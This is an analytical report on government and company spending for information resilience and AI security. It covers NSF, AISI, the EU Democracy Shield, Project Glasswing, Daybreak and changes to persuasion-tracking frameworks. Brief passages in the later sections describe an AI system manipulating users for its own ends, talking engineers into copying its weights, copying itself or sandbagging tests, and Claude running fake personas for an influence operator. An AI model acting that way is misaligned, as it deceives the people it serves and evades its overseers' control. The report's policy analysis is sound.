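NSF said it would no longer support research to combat misinformation if that research could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech in favor of a "preferred narrative". Researchers replied that their work was neither partisan nor censorship. Other scientists had reviewed the projects before NSF approved them. Indicator found no projects that worked directly with a company to remove posts. One studied how people answer hateful or false posts with their own, and others looked for bias among fact-checkers. NSF had supported the field under both parties, with 174 awards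 that mentioned misinformation or disinformation during Trump's first term and 207 under Biden.

NSF objected to how someone could use the research, while the researchers defended what they had done. A program that detects false claims could help a reader check an article or help a government find posts to suppress. But banning everything that officials might misuse would rule out a large part of computer science. Reviewing each project for a connection to content removal would have addressed the concern with much less harm to research.

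### The $1.4 billion figure

A contested figure of $1.4 billion for federal misinformation funding would make the retreat look far larger, but it cannot be the annual cost of the programs described above. If the Global Engagement Center had spent $61 million a year for eight years, its total would be about $490 million. Indicator counted 419 NSF awards between 2015 and 2024 that mentioned misinformation or disinformation. If they averaged about $690,000, as the 136 grants did, they would add $290 million. Together the two come to less than $800 million over most of a decade.

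Reaching $1.4 billion would require adding several other agencies or including awards in which misinformation was a minor part of the work. A public health campaign that spends a little of its budget on answering vaccine rumors could then count in full, as could a contract for software that detects altered images, even if the military wanted it for examining intelligence. Some of that money would belong in the broad count, but someone would first have to check each award and divide the total by the years it covered. NSF's 136 grants are a better guide for the yearly comparison. If they lasted three to five years, as NSF grants often do, they were worth about $19 million to $31 million a year.

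### Public broadcasting

The result is very different if public broadcasting counts as information resilience. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed $535 million in federal money in 2025, mostly to local television and radio stations. That was more than eight times the last budget of the Global Engagement Center. In July 2025, Congress took back the $1.1 billion it had approved for the next two years. The corporation began to close, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

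Trump and his allies in Congress argued that public radio and television were biased and that taxpayers shouldn't have to fund news at all when so much is available elsewhere. This argument differs from the one about censorship because the stations didn't remove anyone else's speech. Supporters of the funding answered that many rural stations depended on it and had no commercial rival that would cover local affairs or broadcast emergency warnings.

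The grants to stations belong in the broad count, like other money for journalism, but the $535 million also paid for children's programs, concerts and transmitters. Good local news probably makes people harder to deceive, although nobody designed the grants for that purpose.

The 2025 budgets of CISA, ASPR and BIS totaled $6.7 billion. The Global Engagement Center and NSF's misinformation grants had together cost about $80 million to $92 million a year, so the physical and technical side received 70 to 85 times as much. Adding public broadcasting to the information side reduces the ratio to about 11 to 1. Both ratios leave out the FBI task force and the intelligence center, whose budgets are unpublished. By the end of 2025, the government had withdrawn most of the information funding counted in either ratio.

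## Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union still pay for both kinds of defense. While the United States was closing its counter-influence offices, the EU set up a center for democratic resilience and Britain announced one for "information defence". So far, there is little identifiable money for either center. The large new sums, especially in Britain, are for biology, cybersecurity and AI testing.

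### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced models and funds research on making them safe. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million a year for the next four years, to "maintain current operations". At the October 2026 exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times what Congress gave CAISI, the American testing center, for 2026.

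That plan is already out of date, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI another £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027. This would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

AISI studies biological and chemical misuse, cyberattacks, alignment and AI's effects on society, including how well chatbots can persuade people. DSIT's plan has a single line for the whole institute, so this report puts AISI's full budget in the general AI safety column, as it does with CAISI's. AISI's persuasion research therefore isn't counted separately, though its budget may be one of the larger ones for such research anywhere. If it took only 2% of a £60 million budget, it would cost about $1.6 million a year, more than twice what Founders Pledge gave for manipulation tests in the first half of 2026.

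The AI Security Institute (AISI) also makes grants to outside researchers. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, to protect infrastructure and social systems that are starting to rely on AI, such as financial markets, healthcare and transportation. A £5 million Challenge Fund has the same limit per project. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the fund covers misuse of AI and failures in critical systems, and is also meant to increase public confidence in the technology. That last aim has little to do with information resilience, which sometimes requires people to trust chatbots less.

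The largest of these programs is the Alignment Project, an international fund that the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in 2025. AISI puts the first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Microsoft and others also gave support. British taxpayers therefore paid less than £21.4 million, and OpenAI's share should count once, as company spending. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that researchers could also get up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

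Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced." He now leads Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's whole first round.

### The October 2026 security package

The extra money for AISI was one of four security items that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced just before the 2026 Budget.

| Item | Amount | Column |
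|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Pathogens |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | General AI safety |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Cyberattacks |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyberattacks |

The four items total £415 million. News reports gave higher totals because the government announced money for industry at the same time, such as £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives a total of about £600 million, and Chapman's *UK Budget 2026* (2026) gives £700 million.

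Defenses against pathogens and cyberattacks get £295 million, or almost $400 million. Healey presented the package as protection against the risks of AI, so the money belongs in the narrow count as well as the broad one. In the United States, billions go to the same defenses, but almost none of the money is specifically for AI. Some of the British money might have gone to these defenses anyway, under another name, since "AI" is an attractive label for a budget announcement. Agencies will also spend the committed money over several years, so the total can't be compared directly with Coefficient's annual figures.

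Little of the biosecurity money goes to chokepoint defenses. A new laboratory will get £100 million to detect and monitor biological threats with AI, and another £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. These measures help once a pathogen exists. The Treasury does not list DNA synthesis screening among the money's purposes. The government published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers in 2024, but issuing guidance costs very little.

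The laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than the cash for the entire biosecurity initiative.

The vulnerability center will use AI to look for cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. If it concentrates on software that many organizations share, it will guard a chokepoint. The Cyber Shield includes £25 million for British companies that develop new defenses.

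None of the four items is for information defense, although the prime minister had announced a new center for it only a month earlier.

### Britain's information defenses

In *Disinformation diplomacy*, a March 2026 report, Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee counted seven departments responsible for countering foreign information manipulation and found nobody in overall charge. The Foreign Office works abroad, the Home Office deals with hostile campaigns aimed at British audiences, and DSIT handles online safety. The others cover defense, elections, the media and national security as a whole.

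The Foreign Office told the committee that limited resources had forced it to concentrate on Russian operations in Europe. Since October 2024, the government has exposed and sanctioned 38 organizations and individuals for Russian information warfare. The committee wants some of the planned increase in defense spending to go to the Foreign Office's new Hybrid Threats Directorate. According to a summary of the evidence by Beyond the Vote, a site that publishes parliamentary transcripts, the minister declined on security grounds to give the directorate's staff numbers or to promise in writing that disinformation posts would survive the Foreign Office's budget cuts.

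The largest identifiable sum is for journalism. The BBC World Service, which broadcasts in more than 40 languages, costs about £400 million a year. The Foreign Office pays £137 million of that, and the rest comes from the license fee that British households pay to watch television. In March 2026, the government promised another £11 million a year for three years, but the committee expects inflation to cancel out the increase. When the BBC gave up an Arabic radio frequency in Lebanon, Russia's Sputnik took it over.

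World Service funding belongs in the broad count, like other public broadcasting, but its audience is mainly abroad, so it does little to protect British voters from manipulation. The BBC's domestic news does more, but counting all the license fee money for domestic services would add billions of pounds, most of it for drama, sport and entertainment.

British officials often compare these budgets with what their opponents spend. A BBC executive told Parliament that Russia and China together spend about £8 billion a year on their broadcasters, and a minister put Russia's propaganda budget at €1.5 billion. These figures are a poor guide to how much defense Britain needs. The Foreign Office considers much of Russia's output low-quality and says few real people engage with it online.

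### The unit that monitors online threats

The National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT), a unit inside DSIT, looks for false or manipulative claims that could threaten national security or public safety. It began early in the COVID-19 pandemic as the Counter Disinformation Unit. By June 2025 its remit covered foreign states, elections, and "risks arising from the use of AI and deepfakes", according to an answer in UK Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025). That makes it one of the few government information-defense units anywhere with AI in their remit.

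NSOIT refers posts that may break a company's own rules to that company, which decides what to do. It can't order a company to delete anything. ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), a ruling by Britain's freedom-of-information regulator, records 180 referrals in 2024, including ten in June, the month before a general election. The unit also paid a contractor, Crisp Thinking, to write reports on the campaign.

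The team's budget can't be included in the comparison. When a member of Parliament asked how many people work on the team, DSIT replied that its size changes with the threat, according to UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Three or four referrals a week do not suggest a large operation, although the team also writes analysis for ministers.

### What the European Democracy Shield adds

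The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented the European Democracy Shield on November 12, 2025, to protect the information space, strengthen elections and independent media, and help citizens resist manipulation. Quaritsch (2025), of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, counted roughly 50 actions in the plan and sorted them into three groups. Some create ways for governments to share information or coordinate, others offer guidance or strengthen existing laws, and the rest provide support such as training, events and new funding opportunities. Many of these actions cost little beyond staff time.

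The Shield is a policy plan that builds heavily on existing EU work. The European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) describes it as a framework to "scale up existing efforts". For example, CADE's *European Commission launches European Democracy Shield and Civil Society Strategy* lists the planned European Network of Fact-Checkers among the Shield's measures, but the Commission had opened a €5 million call for the network seven months earlier. That money should be counted only once, not again as new funding from the Shield.

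The European Centre for Democratic Resilience, the Shield's main new institution, has started work. The European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience* describes it as a "hub for exchange" that brings together the expertise and resources of its members, which include EU institutions and national governments. It relies mostly on staff and money that its members already had, but it could still be very useful if it helps a small country learn about a campaign that its neighbor has already seen.

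The clearest promise of new money is AgoraEU, a program the European Commission has proposed for the EU's next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission's *Stronger measures protect our democracy and civil society* (2025) puts it at €9 billion, apparently rounded up from the €8.6 billion given in DFRLab's *The case for supporting democratic resilience* (2026). DFRLab, a research group that investigates influence operations, says this is more than double the current level. If so, AgoraEU would add more than €600 million a year before adjusting for inflation, provided member states and the European Parliament approve it.

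Only part of that would go to information resilience, because AgoraEU combines existing programs for culture, film, news media, equality and citizens' rights. The Commission proposed about €1.8 billion for culture and €3.2 billion for a media strand that includes cinema and video games. Some of this spending, such as grants to translate novels, would not help people recognize deepfakes.

Current EU funding also tends to go to the countries least exposed to Russian pressure. Western European groups receive €1.50 from the citizens' rights program for every euro that goes to groups in Central and Eastern Europe, according to DFRLab (2026). They receive €4.10 for every euro in the EU's main research program, and only the digital program favors the east.

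### EU spending on cybersecurity and health emergencies

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, has investigated foreign information manipulation since 2015. It publishes its findings and runs the Rapid Alert System, through which member states warn each other about campaigns. Its strategic communication budget, which covers most of this work, was about €11 million in 2021 and may have changed since.

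The EU budgets far more for physical and technical defenses. After COVID-19, it created a health emergency authority, HERA, with a planned budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. Like ASPR in the United States, HERA mainly develops, buys and stockpiles medical supplies. The EU's digital program originally set aside about €1.65 billion for cybersecurity between 2021 and 2027. Together these plans average a little over €1.2 billion a year. That is more than 70 times the diplomatic service's €11 million and the fact-checking call's €5 million combined, even if the call's money is all spent in one year.

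That ratio is close to the American one before 2025, but it is rough because the EU has moved money between programs since it made these plans, and the information total leaves out research grants on disinformation. If everything AgoraEU would replace counted as information resilience, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. As with public broadcasting in the United States, the result depends mostly on how much culture and journalism funding is counted.

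Neither HERA nor the cybersecurity line exists because of AI, so both belong only in the broad count. The EU budgets little for DNA screening. The Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers to screen orders, but companies would pay most of the cost.

The EU has also put part of the cost of information defense on companies. The Digital Services Act requires very large social media platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate. It gives independent researchers a right to some of the platforms' data. Tech Policy Press' *Why the EU Democracy Shield Must Back Promises With Real Funding* objects that this access is of little use to researchers who can't afford to analyze the data.

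### Permanent agencies in Sweden and France

Sweden and France each have a permanent government body for information defense. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, identifies and counters foreign influence campaigns aimed at Sweden. It also trains officials and the public to recognize them, both in peacetime and in preparation for war. One of the first campaigns it faced accused Swedish social services of kidnapping Muslim children. The agency had to explain how child protection works to people who had little reason to trust the government.

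France created VIGINUM, its service against foreign digital interference, in 2021. Its deputy head told a reporter that it acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*). It doesn't investigate French citizens' opinions or rule on whether a claim is true. It detects campaigns, identifies who is behind them and tells the public, but has no explicit mandate to disrupt them.

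Both agencies began with a few dozen employees. At €100,000 a person, a staff of 50 costs €5 million a year, excluding technology and contractors. A country can therefore run such an agency for a small fraction of what it spends on cyber defense.

It is much harder to tell what the money achieves. In 2023, many people in France believed that bedbugs were spreading across the country, and some posts falsely blamed Ukrainian refugees. The following year, a French minister said that accounts linked to Russia had amplified the story. By then it had reached news outlets abroad, including the BBC. An agency can count exposing such a campaign as a success, even though in this case the exposure came after the panic. The exposure may have made people more skeptical of the next story, but a count of exposed campaigns doesn't measure that.

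### Foreign states, platforms and AI

European information defenses are mostly designed to counter foreign governments that use fake accounts to deceive the public. The Foreign Affairs Committee describes more than 1,300 accounts on X that posed as young Scots who wanted independence. After American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, the accounts posted praise for Iran's supreme leader, then returned to Scottish politics.

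This work discusses AI mainly as a way to make campaigns cheaper. The committee mentions deepfakes of female candidates in Moldova, Ukraine and Georgia. Witnesses also warned it that propagandists are planting false stories for AI models to pick up, particularly in languages other than English. Martin cites a New York Times report that by September 2026 state-linked groups in Iran and China and a private Israeli firm had started to run influence campaigns largely through autonomous AI.

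Even in those campaigns, people chose the goal. The existing rules are poorly suited to an AI system that manipulates people for its own ends. Britain's foreign interference offense requires proof that a foreign power was behind the activity, which has made it hard to use even against states. VIGINUM's remit is also limited to foreign operations. Its analysts might notice a network of fake accounts that an AI system had set up for itself, because it could look much like a Russian one, but they would not see a chatbot persuading one person at a time.

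The work closest to this danger is done by AI testers and regulators, who are separate from the staff who track foreign propaganda. AISI studies persuasion by AI models, and the EU AI Office can enforce rules on advanced models, although it needed outside help to develop manipulation tests.

### Too small, or too dangerous

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced Britain's National Centre for Information Defence at the United Nations on September 22, 2026. It is meant to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation, which goes further than VIGINUM's mandate. The Cabinet Office is leading the early work with intelligence agencies, police and social media companies. Burnham did not announce a budget. Joe Devanny of King's College London said the center could be anything from a new name for existing work to a serious change of approach.

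Many supporters of this work think governments spend too little on it. The committee called the Foreign Office's lack of resources "unacceptable". The Brussels Times' *Fight for democratic resilience* says the EU has spent a lot on countering disinformation and on media literacy, but usually through small, separate, fixed-term projects. It calls for the new center to find out which projects worked and expand them. The article accepts that some projects achieved little, which makes its argument better than a simple demand for more money. European Partnership for Democracy's *The European Democracy Shield* (2025), an assessment by a network of democracy groups, is more favorable. It credits the Shield with taking up most of the network's recommendations and notes that the Commission acknowledges the need for more support.

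Other critics think such units are dangerous at any size. *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* (Hurfurt, 2026) cites British units that accused newspapers of spreading disinformation and a military unit that monitored members of Parliament. NSOIT's predecessor reportedly flagged posts by senior politicians for deletion. *Minister rebuffs concern about rebranded anti-disinformation unit* (Trendall, 2024) quotes a peer who saw "worrying overreach". The government responds that NSOIT monitors themes and trends rather than individuals.

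The government has made that answer difficult to check. When someone asked for the contractor's reports from the last full week of the 2024 election campaign, DSIT replied that it had deleted all but one under its normal retention policy. It first withheld the number of referrals for June 2024 on national security grounds, then disclosed nine months later that there had been ten. It is hard to see how a foreign government could have used that figure, and keeping it secret encouraged suspicions that releasing it may have eased. However, the regulator accepted that DSIT could black out parts of the surviving report, which concerned suspected interference by a foreign state.

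Nina Jankowicz led a disinformation board at the US Department of Homeland Security that collapsed within months in 2022, after opponents portrayed it as a censorship office. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, Jankowicz (2026) asks whether Britain's center can survive a similar attack. A larger budget would not protect it, since Congress and the Trump administration closed the American offices for political reasons.

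The committee wants Britain's center to have a legal basis and answer to Parliament. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank, also hopes it will become an agency accountable to Parliament instead of another unit in the Cabinet Office. Such an agency would have to publish its budget, and members of Parliament could ask which posts it had referred and why.

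## AI developers and social media platforms

Companies disclose less about their defenses than governments do, and they mostly disclose what they give away. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more than $1.1 billion in help against cyberattacks, nearly all of it as free or discounted use of their own models. Neither company seems to have offered nearly as much help against persuasion. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States.

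### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company kept it from the public because it thought no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On April 7, it instead gave selected organizations early access so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

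Much of this work guards a chokepoint, as the Log4j repair did. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to check that a bank's website is real.

Anthropic promised Project Glasswing up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. According to Zemlin's *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026), $2.5 million of the donations would go to two open-source security projects at the Linux Foundation, which Zemlin runs, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, many of them in power, water and healthcare, but no more money. If the original credits had to cover everyone, the average available per partner fell from about $2 million to $500,000.

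In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund, again in credits, for groups that help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The company also confirmed that it had paid the $4 million. The new fund brings the total to $139 million, about 3% of it in cash.

### What the credits cost

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $125 per million written. Providing those tokens costs the company less. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, puts the company's margin at 85%. If that is a gross margin and holds for Mythos, the $135 million in credits would cost Anthropic about $20 million, and the donations would be about a sixth of the real expense.

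The cost could be much higher if Anthropic is short of computing power, because free use would then displace paying customers. It could also be lower, since $100 million is a ceiling and some credits may go unused. Anthropic also gets some of the benefit, because it sells a security product and can show partners what its models can do. Several of those partners, including Apple and JPMorganChase, could easily have paid for the credits.

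The 3% figure leaves out some cash. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to check what its models find, presumably for a fee, but has not published the cost. The partners' engineers also have to repair the flaws, and their salaries may well exceed the value of the credits.

### What the program found

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

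Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, but they can follow the flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's counts of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
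| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but thousands were still unfixed. A patch also protects only the people who install it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the gap between 217 and 629 to different counting methods. Anthropic marks 217 entries as fixed in its public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. The higher number is therefore the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, but Cornelißen runs a smaller scanning project and so has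 an interest too.

VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are real, but outside firms reviewed only 6,376 of them, about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The results for curl, a free tool for transferring data, are much worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports and examined 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. curl is a single, unusually well-examined project, so its error rate may not be typical.

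VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since the program exists to repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and the number would also be low if the program were working.

The duplicates are more useful for judging the value of the spending. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 entries in its ledger as duplicates, compared with two in early September. If other people are finding the same flaws, some of the repairs would have happened without Glasswing. Anthropic instead concludes that attackers will find the flaws too. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) normally gives maintainers 30 days, down from 90, before the company publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027.

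### Too few people to make repairs

The shorter deadline will put more pressure on maintainers who are already overloaded. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In October, the company launched a free scanner that maintainers can request. Anthropic had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), and with the scanner, maintainers do more of the checking themselves. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd also found experts who regard repair as the real bottleneck.

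Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but Anthropic says much of the gap arises because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

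Credits can help with this, since models now write many of the patches, but credits can't pay a maintainer to spend a week reading those patches. Another million dollars in cash would probably do more for open-source security than another million in credits. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for this kind of work from technology companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division. That total may include Glasswing's $2.5 million, so the two programs come to between $14 million and $16.5 million in cash.

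### OpenAI's billion dollars and other credits

OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders is nominally seven times the size of Anthropic's program. OpenAI president Greg Brockman announced it on September 3, 2026, at a summit of 300 security leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The program is for organizations that can't afford strong defenses, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Most of the protection it provides is diffuse, though open-source projects can also apply.

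Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit for OpenAI's own products and says the company wants recipients to use it within six months. The sum also covers training and technical support, so some of it will pay for staff. In a related offer, OpenAI gives verified government defenders one of its Daybreak services at half the commercial price, so it still earns revenue from each agency that accepts.

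At the margin reported for Anthropic, $1 billion of credits would cost about $150 million to provide. OpenAI's costs may be quite different, and utilities with few technical staff may be unable to use their share in six months.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as "Critical" for its hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Part of the gift therefore offsets a danger that OpenAI's own product may increase. Other developers would probably have released similar models soon, and the utilities would have needed help then too.

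The table lists the main company programs and pooled funds. All the entries are promises except Anthropic's donations.

| Program | Stated value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Credits, discounts, training and support |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | up to $100 million | Credits |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits |
| Anthropic, donations to open-source groups | $4 million | Cash |
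| OpenAI and Anthropic, British biosecurity laboratory | up to £200 million | Credits |
| NVIDIA, British researchers | $250 million over five years | Computing power |
| OpenAI, credits on Amazon's cloud | up to $25 million | Credits |
| Linux Foundation, open-source security grants | $12.5 million | Cash |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | more than $10 million | Cash |

The narrow count includes the cyber programs because the companies present them as a response to AI-enabled hacking. NVIDIA's gift belongs in the general column at most, since researchers can use computing power for almost anything. The Amazon credits, described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*, are also for protecting essential services and may be part of the Daybreak billion, so adding them could count the same money twice.

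### The companies' joint research fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced models. Its AI Safety Fund, created in late 2023, pays independent researchers. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at more than $10 million, contributed by the companies and by philanthropists. Jaan Tallinn was one of the philanthropists, so the total may include some of the giving described earlier.

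The fund has invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content (images, sound, video or text made by AI). Synthetic content is the only one of the four that falls mainly under information resilience. If the money were split equally, it would get about $2.5 million, or less than $1 million a year since the fund began. The actual share could be smaller or larger, but even the whole fund is only 1% of the list value of OpenAI's cyber program.

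Companies have made a few other gifts for information resilience. In 2023, OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits to help local newsrooms experiment with AI. Because this gift mainly helps newsrooms use AI, it belongs only in the broad count. In 2024, OpenAI joined Microsoft in a $2 million fund to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI and deception, which clearly belongs in the narrow count.

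### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

A developer can also defend people against persuasion by testing its models and refusing to release any that are too manipulative. OpenAI once had a formal rule for this in its Preparedness Framework, which lists the abilities the company must measure before a release and the safeguards they require. The first version, from December 2023, tracked hacking, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion, and rated each as low, medium, high or critical.

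A model reached the medium level for persuasion if its writing changed people's beliefs about as well as typical human writing. A model at the high level would be as persuasive as someone able to shift opinion across a country, and one at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model rated medium, but it could release one rated high only if safeguards lowered its rating to medium. It rated GPT-4o and o1, two of its 2024 models, as medium.

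OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a category. The company now tracks an ability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself met these criteria. OpenAI created a second list for dangers it still wants to study, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, but left persuasion off that list too. It would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

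OpenAI did not explain in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed. It seems unlikely to have been measurability, because OpenAI had been measuring persuasion. In one test, people compared a model's arguments with those that users had posted on a Reddit forum where members ask others to change their minds. Such tests can't show what a model would achieve in a long campaign, but tests of biological knowledge are similarly limited, since they don't establish whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

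The last two criteria better justify the change. Propaganda is ancient, and a false belief, unlike a released pathogen, can be countered with argument and usually spreads slowly enough for someone to notice and do so. OpenAI also reserves "severe" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it is hard to connect one model's persuasive skill to losses of that size. But this reasoning applies better to mass propaganda than to persuasion as a route to catastrophe. An AI system that talked a few engineers into copying its weights, or an officer into obeying a false order, could do irreversible harm before anyone knew something was wrong.

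Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, criticized OpenAI for ignoring context, such as the greater risk that children and people in authoritarian countries may face. Another safety researcher, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service.

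That last view is persuasive when a customer wants to run a network of fake accounts, because OpenAI can close the customer's account. Terms of service offer less protection if the model itself begins to manipulate its users. OpenAI's behavior rules forbid that, but the framework does not now require the company to assess how well a model can manipulate users before releasing it.

### Google's threshold and Anthropic's rules

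Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google must then review whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model.

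The definition leaves Google to judge which situations carry high stakes, how large a change is substantial, and how much of the resulting harm to attribute to the model. The definition also concerns how well a model manipulates people when told to, whereas FAR.AI's test of Gemini measured whether the model would try. A company needs both measurements because a model that is both skilled at manipulation and willing to attempt it is more dangerous than a model that is only one or the other.

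Anthropic has never had a persuasion threshold like OpenAI's old one. It acknowledged the risk in a note in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the other two frameworks, but considered the ability too poorly understood for a firm commitment. Anthropic has since revised the policy but, according to Founders Pledge, still did not formally track manipulation in 2026. Like OpenAI, it relies on usage rules, which ban influence operations and election interference, and on investigators who look for violations.

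These choices also affect spending. A company that tracks an ability has to pay for tests and safeguards before every major release, while one that relies on usage rules can decide each year how many investigators to employ. Neither approach produces a public spending figure.

### Investigators without a public budget

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all employ people who look for influence operations on their services. Investigators at an AI company can see what a propagandist asks a model to write, sometimes before anything appears in public, while social media companies can see the accounts that post the result. By sharing what they find, they can catch operations that one of them would miss alone.

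In May 2024, OpenAI published its first detailed report on influence operations, which described five campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments, translate articles and correct their English. OpenAI closed their accounts and judged that none of the campaigns had reached a large real audience. By October 2025, it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including networks of criminals and hackers as well as propagandists.

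In 2025, Anthropic found a more unusual case, in which a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. Claude wrote some of the posts and also decided when each persona should comment on, like or share a real person's post. The campaign did not go viral, and its operator seems to have cared more about lasting influence than quick attention.

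Without the FBI task force's leads, the companies depend more on these teams, but no company publishes what it spends on them. The nearest figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security since 2016, including about $5 billion in the previous year. That total also covers removing spam, scams, violent posts and images of child abuse, so the share spent on countering influence operations is unknown.

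The teams are probably small by comparison. If a company employed 50 investigators at $500,000 each, it would spend $25 million a year. Even if all five companies spent that much, the total would be $125 million, an eighth of the list value of OpenAI's cyber credits, though the companies would be spending cash rather than giving away credits.

An AI company's investigators can't see how people use a model after downloading its weights. A propagandist who fears losing an account with the AI company can run a downloaded model privately, and then only the social media company can catch the campaign.

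### Meta's payments to fact-checkers

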